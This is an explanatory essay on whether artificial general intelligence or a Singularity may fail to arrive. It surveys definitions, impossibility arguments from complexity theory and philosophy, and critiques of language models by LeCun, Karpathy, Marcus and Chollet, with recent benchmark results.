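# Why artificial general intelligence may not arrive, and why planning for many interacting AGI systems still matters

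## What would it mean for AGI, or a Singularity, not to arrive?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or group of systems, that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build it within a decade. The Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress becomes extremely fast because machines improve the technology that improves them. The mechanism usually proposed is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation builds a better one in less time than the last.

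Sceptics doubt that AGI will arrive, that a Singularity will follow, or both, and their grounds differ widely. One may think AGI will never come, another may expect it in 2080, and a third may expect it soon but without a Singularity following. Evidence for one of these views often doesn't support the others. The difference matters because governments and firms have to decide how far to prepare for an economy in which many highly capable systems, with different owners and aims, trade and compete with one another.

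### What the present systems are

Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its builders feed it text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and the function assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can reproduce a good deal of grammar, fact and programming, because all of these help to predict text. In further training, people supply good answers for the model to imitate. Developers also set it problems with checkable solutions, such as code that must pass a test, and reinforce whatever led to success.

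On its own, the model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal, by putting it inside another program. That program supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. It then carries out the commands the model writes, adds the results to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the job ends. An agent need not be general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, includes a scale that runs from an agent that can master one game but cannot transfer that skill to closely related domains, to one that can do every human cognitive task.

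Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so researchers also measure effective compute, which counts algorithmic gains as if they were extra compute.

### Three definitions and one imaginary system

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition at the start of this section is a little easier to meet, because it covers only cognitive work and requires only that AI match humans.

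Surveys of AI researchers use much stricter definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour, which arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

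Suppose a system can do all desk work, such as keeping accounts, writing software, drafting contracts and answering customers, as well as a good professional, but can't do physical work. Under the cognitive-work definition it is AGI. It is not HLMI, because it cannot install the electrical wiring in a new home, which was one of the tasks in the survey. Full automation of labour has not arrived either, because no machine can take over the occupations of electrician and surgeon. The system would also miss both survey thresholds if an hour of its bookkeeping cost more than an hour of a bookkeeper's time. Whether it satisfies OpenAI's wording is harder to say, since the charter does not restrict itself to cognitive work and the answer depends on how much of the economy's value comes from desk work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario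 Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and its authors checked, point out that OpenAI's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

Respondents' forecasts for the two survey definitions were about seventy years apart, a gap that Grace and colleagues call surprising and cannot explain. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may have read "full automation" as requiring adoption, despite the instruction not to, or thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious.

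"Late" is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it reaches widely used products, and when productivity or employment measurably changes. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after initial adoption. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag may be shorter for AGI. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

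### Where the Singularity idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the name "singularity" to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used it in a 1983 opinion article, and notes that Stanislaw Ulam had already recalled John von Neumann speaking of an approaching "singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea and relied more on the long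 acceleration of technology than on Good's argument.

Some of the predicted dates have already passed. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, although Chalmers reports that the range in Vinge's essay extended to 2030. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, also 2030, has not yet passed. Missed dates are a reason to distrust the forecasters, but they do little to weaken Good's argument, which contains no date.

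Writers also disagree about what "singularity" means. In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity requires hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so that the quantity reaches infinity in finite time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, observe that in finite systems friction normally bends such growth into an S-curve long before that point. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity in every careful account. Discontinuity here means a break beyond which people cannot foresee events. The physicist Eric Chaisson, who counts as a critic of the Singularity, rejects the discontinuity but accepts the acceleration and expects machines far cleverer than people.

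Chalmers, a philosopher, did the most to make the dispute tractable, by breaking the argument for a Singularity into premises that an opponent can deny one at a time. The first, equivalence, is that there will be AI at human level. The second, extension, is that AI beyond the most intelligent human will follow soon after. The third, amplification, is that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. All three are conditional on no disaster, ban or loss of interest intervening. Amplification rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks this thesis is the most promising place to attack the argument. For example, a 10% gain in one generation might yield only 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the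 gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about a fifth above where it began.

That would stop the explosion but would not rule out AGI. The series starts from a machine that already exceeds human ability, and an objection to amplification gives no reason to think that nobody can build that first machine. If engineers emulated a human brain in software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, they would have human-level AI, but a more faithful copy would be no cleverer. AGI could therefore in principle arrive by a method that cannot be extended to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers himself doubts that progress would stop there, since emulated brains running fast or in large groups could help to find a better method.

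Conversely, even a proof that AGI was unattainable would not quite rule out a Singularity. Chalmers restates the argument for a Singularity without relying on general intelligence. His version needs only one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and some correlation between that capacity and others that people care about. Machines with such a capacity might speed up technology enormously and still fail at much of the work that AGI covers.

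### Five denials

People who say that "it won't happen" may mean any of five things. The strongest claim is that AGI is impossible, meaning that no machine of any design could do most cognitive work as well as people. One working system would refute this, however it was built and whatever it cost. The system would not need to be conscious or to understand anything, because the definition concerns work. Partial successes cannot settle the question, because a sceptic can always say that the impossible part is whatever machines have yet to do. If the claim is true, present methods cannot reach AGI either, and it hardly matters whether resources run out first. The forecast of AGI without a Singularity would also be false, since it requires AGI to arrive. Any of the other four claims could still be true if this one is false.

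A more modest claim is that present methods cannot produce AGI. Chalmers held a similar view in 2010. He thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, yet he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half and took the Singularity seriously. Doubts about method are usually doubts about timing. In the RAND summary of expert positions, those who think AGI needs targeted changes of design expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while those who think deep learning (the training of large neural networks, including language models) will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. A system that met the definition of AGI would refute the claim if it were built with today's methods, only larger and trained for longer. But the methods keep changing, so this test is meaningful only if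 the sceptic says beforehand which additions would count as a new method. Even if the sceptic is right, AGI may still arrive by another method, and a Singularity may follow.

AGI might also fail to arrive because money, chips or electricity run out, even if the methods are adequate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending on it grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Spending seems the most likely of the three to stop growing. If it did, their estimates imply that the other two would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. A stall in spending would therefore be more certain to delay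 AGI than to prevent it. The arrival of AGI while resources were still growing would refute the prediction that they will run out first. Another year of growth without AGI would only leave less time for the prediction to come true. The prediction is compatible with every other argument that AGI won't arrive, although it adds little if AGI is impossible anyway.

The claim that AGI will arrive without a Singularity differs from the others because it assumes AGI, so it cannot be combined with the claim that AGI is impossible. It is compatible with the view that present methods fall short, or that resources will stall for a time, provided that AGI eventually arrives. It would be refuted if AI systems took over AI research and progress then sped up, generation after generation. A rising share of automated research would not be enough to refute it, because, as Sarma and colleagues warn, laboratories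 may need the extra automation merely to keep up their present pace. The relevant measure is how much faster capabilities improve. AGI could still be disruptive without a Singularity, since the imaginary desk worker described above could take over most office work without ever designing a better version of itself.

### The objection that AGI is no single event

The remaining form of denial rejects the question itself. On this view, abilities advance unevenly, so there is no moment at which AGI arrives or fails to arrive. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the phrase "human-level" because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and because nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to combine the scores. Definitions of AGI also conflict. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several, including one from a reported agreement between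 OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI exists once OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits, which tests the business as much as the technology. OpenAI now says less about AGI than it used to. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published this year deal more with the present than the 2018 charter did.

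AI progress is uneven. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to wire a house in 17 years and to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22. Three years later, Genewein and colleagues cited a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs. If those results stand, machines reached the mathematics milestone about two decades earlier than researchers expected.

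A single number can hide the weak points in such a profile. Sarma and colleagues describe a scheme by Dan Hendrycks and others that scores AI systems across ten cognitive domains and gives GPT-4 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, 57%, with severe gaps in long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. Scores of 90 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 50, but a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. The paper proposes computing a range of averages, from lenient to strict, and counting as progress only the gains that still appear under the strict ones.

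Sarma and colleagues reply that the definition is coherent if AGI means doing every task at expert level, and that the uneven frontier just hasn't passed human level everywhere yet. This reply works for demanding definitions such as HLMI, but less well for any definition containing the word "most", because the date then depends on how the tasks are weighted. They concede that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt forecasts of a single year, but hardly a reason to doubt the prospect of very capable machines.

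This denial would lose its force if the weak abilities caught up, so that one system met the loose and the strict definitions of AGI within a year or two of each other, and it would be vindicated if the gap were decades. Either way, the other four denials survive, but their defenders have to restate them for particular abilities, by saying which kinds of work are beyond any machine, present methods or the money available, and which kinds, once automated, would speed up the rest. It would also be unwise to wait for the threshold before acting, since systems may become dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before they are general by anyone's definition. And if general ability first appears in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone (a patchwork AGI), there may be no single system to test.

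## Is AGI impossible in principle?

The claim that AGI is impossible in principle covers machines of every design, so even justified complaints about today's language models can't establish it. There are two recent arguments for this claim, one based on the kind of system a human mind is and the other on the mathematics of learning by example.

### Minds that nobody can model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith defend the thesis of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that computers can only execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models. In their view, human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They think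 a partial model isn't enough because intelligent behaviour needs the whole system in working order, and they cite the effects of brain disease and psychoactive drugs as evidence. They conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence.

A complex system, in their sense, evolves and never settles into equilibrium. Its parts depend on one another and on context, and even the range of states open to it changes. They argue that faster hardware wouldn't help, because we lack a model to run on it. They are strict materialists, who think the mind is entirely physical.

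The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same averages as looking at all possible cases at once. The argument uses the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is, over time, equally likely to be anywhere, so an observer can learn about all the molecules by following one. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ or the average over time never settles, and what happens in one case depends on where it started and what has happened since.

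They illustrate this with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The expected factor is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once, in either order, turns $100 into $90. Over many rounds, wins and losses roughly balance, so the typical player's wealth changes by a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, each round, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, a player who started with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts, but the typical player has about 50 cents.

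Machine learning fits a model to past examples. Any guarantee that the model will do as well on new examples assumes that they come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the situations in human life do not come from a fixed distribution. In their view, the situations a system meets in use will always differ from those it learned from, so low training error does not guarantee good performance later.

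This is a real difficulty for machine learning, but a method can succeed without a guarantee. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack recurrent patterns, so such a simple case does not generalise to them. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, and whether human affairs lack patterns that a machine could learn is an empirical question. Human affairs clearly have some such patterns, since this year's invoices, contracts and customer complaints look much like last year's.

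The argument also seems to rule out things that machines already do. Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature, including the atmosphere, as complex and non-ergodic, but computers forecast the weather several days ahead from incomplete models and imperfect measurements. They can answer that they allow partial models, but then they need to show that most cognitive work requires more than partial models, and the evidence from brain disease doesn't show that. Conversation is a harder case for them. In a 2021 paper they argued that AI models could not emulate dialogue, because speakers keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions, and they still list dialogue among the capacities that express the mind's complexity. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Someone could deny that this is dialogue in the full sense, but a definition of AGI in terms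 of work requires only that the customer gets a good answer.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. If so, acting well in an open world does not require a complete mathematical model of it, since nobody has one. They would presumably reply that a machine, unlike a brain, can only run models. That is true, but the builders of a learning machine need not understand what it learns. No engineer wrote out the grammar of English for language models, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that these models get syntax mostly right.

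### Could a computer simulate a brain?

The best-known reply to arguments of this kind starts from the premise that the brain is a physical system. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems to the standard he set. If he was right, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

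Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture and that, with small exceptions, physics has good models only of artificial or highly idealised settings. Both points are fair, but gaps in physicists' models don't show that nature does anything a computer couldn't simulate.

They make a stronger case when they question where the simulation's inputs would come from. Someone would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as that of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure that state. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, offers a little support from neuroscience, arguing that complexity may limit how far researchers can match behaviour to brain measurements at all. But a simulation of every particle is the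 most demanding kind. If what matters for behaviour is how neurons are connected and when they fire, most of the detail about particles is irrelevant, much as the position of each atom in a computer chip is irrelevant to a spreadsheet. Nobody knows yet how much detail would be enough.

Their last answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. Here they seem to concede the main point. A living accountant's brain also follows only one such path and can't predict an open environment, but she does her job. An exact simulation of her, with the same files and telephone, would do it too, and simulations of enough people in enough professions would together meet the definition of AGI.

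Landgrebe and Smith write that simulation might be possible in principle even if the models stay out of reach in practice. Their impossibility claim therefore depends on a prediction that scientists will never obtain adequate models, by hand or by machine learning. That prediction may be right, but mathematics alone does not establish it. They also argue that benchmark scores overstate what AI can do, but grant that this doesn't prove their thesis.

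A machine does not have to copy the mind to do the same work. A pocket calculator does sums without imitating how people do arithmetic, and chess programs beat grandmasters by searching far more positions than a person could. These examples are far from showing that AGI is possible, because chess has fixed rules and most jobs don't. But they do show that "no machine can do what the mind does" doesn't follow from "nobody can model the whole mind".

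### A theorem about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept much of what Landgrebe and Smith deny. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They ask how hard it would be to find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour.

The thought experiment involves an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw samples from a distribution D, where each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and the engineer can use any learning method, present or future. The only limit is that the finished program must be short enough to fit into the available memory.

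The standard of success is very low. Suppose that in each situation 4 out of 16 possible behaviours would be humanly appropriate, so that random choice succeeds 25% of the time. The engineer's program only has to do slightly better than 25%. In symbols, a program A succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a situation, B_s is the set of appropriate behaviours, B is the set of all behaviours and n is the number of bits that describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations grow longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The learning method doesn't even have to find such a program every time, provided that its chance of doing so doesn't shrink faster than that either.

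Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n³, and intractable otherwise. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Strictly, they claim that the problem is NP-hard, meaning a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a human-like machine is possible in principle, but argue that building one would take astronomical resources, so whatever companies produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy".

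The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver receives samples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If a fast method for learning human-like behaviour existed, the solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh samples. If that program beat chance, the solver could conclude that a perfect predictor exists, and if it didn't, that there is almost certainly none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist.

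Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, rejects the step that substitutes bit strings for human situations. The journal that carried the theorem published his objection in 2026. The paper that presents the theorem introduces D as the distribution of what people do, but its proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on Hirahara's strings. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, and computer scientists had known roughly that since the 1980s.

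Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and photographs show objects. A computer can easily produce data in which a learner would find nothing to learn, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input too thoroughly for anyone to reverse. But nobody has shown that what people do at work resembles such data.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "situations and behaviours" with "images and their labels". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no program could feasibly learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Researchers had built programs that learned to do this by 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell light pictures from dark ones. He compares the error to calling a particular puzzle hard because the hardest puzzles of its type are hard.

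The proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Van Rooij attaches some importance to this restriction, and it is the closest thing to an answer that Guerzhoy reports. Guerzhoy replies that such distributions can still include strings no person would be likely to produce. Someone might also try to repair the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. But it is far from obvious that people do this, and if the training data include their written working, the learning problem may become much easier. A repair would also need to define "human-like" mathematically and account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others, which can make an otherwise infeasible search feasible. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and nobody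 has proved that it is.

The low standard of success also makes the theorem hard to apply to human behaviour. If it did apply, no feasible method could produce a program that matched people even slightly better than chance. Yet language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail even the low standard and look human only in undemanding tests, but a program can make many unhuman errors and still beat a random guess. A defender could reply that the theorem concerns situations that grow without limit, so no finite system can contradict it. But the situations people face at work are also finite, and the theorem does not establish the length at which the computation becomes infeasible.

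### Children and evolution

Children learn to behave like people from far less data than Dr. Ingenia has. If the theorem ruled out every way of learning human behaviour, it would seem to rule out children's learning too. A defender of the theorem could reasonably reply that children inherit a brain suited to the task. But that would mean a good inductive bias makes the problem tractable, and engineers can look for one too.

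Running an existing mind can't be intractable. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that cognitive scientists generally assume human thinking has to finish in a realistic time with the resources people have. A process that needed millions of years and more particles than the universe contains could not be how anyone thinks. So the dispute is about whether a feasible search can find such a system, and evolution did find one.

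Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, challenges the view that minds are physical but producing them is intractable. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such minds is intractable, then either P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture behind intractability results, is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The unlikely event is consistent with our existence, since only planets where it happened would have anyone to ask about it, but it is a lot to assume in support of one argument about machines.

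Evolution also raises a problem for Landgrebe and Smith, because it produced intelligence without a mathematical model of it. They can correctly reply that evolution produced organisms, not programs, which returns the dispute to whether computers can do the same work by other means. Evolution does show that a physical process can produce general intelligence, but natural selection had billions of years and a whole planet, and it did not have to work in software. Engineers may lack the resources to achieve the same result for a very long time.

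### Older arguments about rules, understanding and proof

Philosophers argued about the limits of machines long before language models existed. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, remark that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That is a reason to be wary of claims that AI can't do something, though it doesn't refute any particular claim. Some of the older arguments aren't about what machines can do.

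Hubert Dreyfus's argument was about behaviour. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, AI researchers were trying to write human knowledge down as facts and rules. Dreyfus held that skilled people see at once what matters in a situation because they have bodies and long practice. A programmer who tried to write this sense of relevance as rules would need more rules to decide when those applied, and so on without end. This was a strong objection to the programs of the time, but it is weaker against neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of written rules. Dreyfus later acknowledged the difference, but doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise as people do. Even if he was right, his objection applies only to certain kinds of machine.

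In 1980, John Searle used the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rulebook he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. A common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. This dispute hardly matters if AGI is defined by the work it can do, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are good. The room could answer a firm's Chinese letters whether or not it understood them.

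In 1961, J. R. Lucas used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system with explicit rules and basic arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas said that a theorem-proving machine amounts to such a system, but a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so the mathematician is not that machine. His argument concerns behaviour, since it identifies something that people can supposedly do and the machine can't. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and nobody could know that about a program as complicated as a mind. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem puts no such limit on a machine that does the same. In addition, hardly any paid work requires the ability Lucas describes.

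Roger Penrose took the argument further in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later books. He starts from mathematical understanding but also draws a conclusion about behaviour, that human mathematicians can do things no digital computer can. He proposes that the brain uses a physical process that no ordinary computer could calculate, which, as Guerzhoy notes, leaves room for thought to be another kind of computation. If Penrose is right, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is false and the simulation reply fails, but no accepted physical theory contains such a process. The machine-checked proofs that AI systems now write don't refute him, because any proof a computer can check is already within what a formal system can prove. His conclusion applies only to digital computers, so engineers who understood the missing physics could still try to build a machine that used it.

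## Do today's methods lack something that general intelligence needs?

The best-known critics of language models think today's methods lack some ability that general intelligence needs, though few of them think AGI is impossible. They disagree about which ability is missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, points to knowledge of the physical world and to planning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software, points to learning on the job. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, says the models become unreliable when a problem differs from their training examples. François Chollet, a software engineer, says they need far too much practice to learn anything new, and he built a series of tests, ARC-AGI, to measure this.

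### The physical world

LeCun expects a system trained mainly on text to lack a world model, an internal simulation of what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted differently. Writers rarely describe how objects fall, roll and break, but a child sees it happen. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly 2 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun doesn't think predicting video pixel by pixel would solve the problem, because many details of a scene, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable. He wants networks that predict only an abstract summary of the next moment.

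Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested this idea in 2025 with a system called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then use robot arms to pick up and put down objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. So his approach works on simple tasks, but that doesn't show that language models can't do them.

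Language models have become fairly good at such tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) includes results from an early version of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) examines an earlier OpenAI model, released in September, and concludes that it comes close to the maximum score on many isolated tests of physical tasks if it has enough time and a good harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages its memory). It still has trouble carrying skills from one task to another, completing long tasks and recovering from failures.

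GPT-6 Astra also came first in the standard version of *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robots, but it succeeded less often there than in a "privileged" version. In robotics, "privileged" usually means that the system is given exact information about the scene that it would otherwise have to perceive. If that is the meaning here, perception is part of the difficulty. The models clearly have some usable knowledge of the physical world, so LeCun's objection now looks like a doubt about reliability. The objection also matters less if AGI is defined by cognitive work than if the definition includes physical work such as plumbing.

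### Planning

LeCun also argues that small errors compound over long tasks. Suppose each piece of text a language model produces has a small chance e of making the answer irreversibly wrong. The chance that an answer of n pieces stays right is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of a thousand pieces has a 37% chance of staying right.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Developers now train models to write out long chains of reasoning, and the models often go back and correct a step. An agent that writes software can also run it and fix what fails.

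*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, provides some of the best evidence on LeCun's side. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, and increased the number of disks. The models solved the small versions but failed almost completely beyond a certain size, even when given the method. Critics replied that the largest versions needed longer answers than the models were allowed to give. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767. The critics added that a model can write a short program that lists the moves.

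Newer models do write such programs. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, let GPT-6 Astra execute code during a maze-like game with guards. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. A sceptic could reasonably say that the search program did the planning, but the model wrote that program, and an employer would care only whether the two together got the job done.

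### Learning after training

Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models cannot learn continually. Training sets a model's parameters, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything the model picks up during a job exists only as text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and is lost afterwards unless a program saves it. Further training on new material can degrade what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A new employee, by contrast, usually becomes much more useful over the first six months.

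Developers have partial remedies. An agent can keep notes and read them later. A program can also briefly adjust the model's parameters for the problem at hand, which is called test-time training. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that this technique reached 53.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI in the 2024 competition. But notes take up space in the context window, and the competition programs learned only enough to solve a puzzle, not enough to do a job. Of the objections, Karpathy's is probably the one we can learn least about from current tests, because a test that lasts an afternoon can't show what a system would learn in a year.

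### Unfamiliar problems

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus described a small neural network that had to copy binary numbers. He trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, and it failed on odd ones because it had learned that the last digit was always 0. A person would have seen the copying rule at once. He thinks today's models have the same weakness on a far larger scale, and wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules.

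In a related argument, Princeton researchers Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) hold in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where people have already worked out precise abstractions. Case and Danger offer some evidence for hybrids of symbolic and neural systems in their self-published *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their purely symbolic program solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

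Karpathy's concern about reliability comes from self-driving cars. He says that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the last. Anecdotal complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra fit this concern. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays reports that the model stops during long tasks to ask odd questions and repeats steps in loops.

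### A test of learning

In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet distinguishes skill, which he compares to travelling on existing roads, from intelligence, which he compares to building roads to new places. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while leading language models train on more than ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many. A model needs many examples because each correction in training is tiny. Once trained, it can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context window, and the dispute is about how far that ability extends.

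Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers don't help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas, such as objects and simple geometry. Version 2 puzzles combine more steps and take people about five minutes, compared with thirty seconds for version 1.

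Version 2 of the ARC-AGI benchmark appeared in March 2025. GPT-4.5 scored 0% on it, and o3, an early reasoning model, scored 1 to 2%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, and in November GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Version 3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but gets no instructions and has to work out even the aim. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for tests that the organisers run, and 55 are for competitions (*Schema*, 2026).

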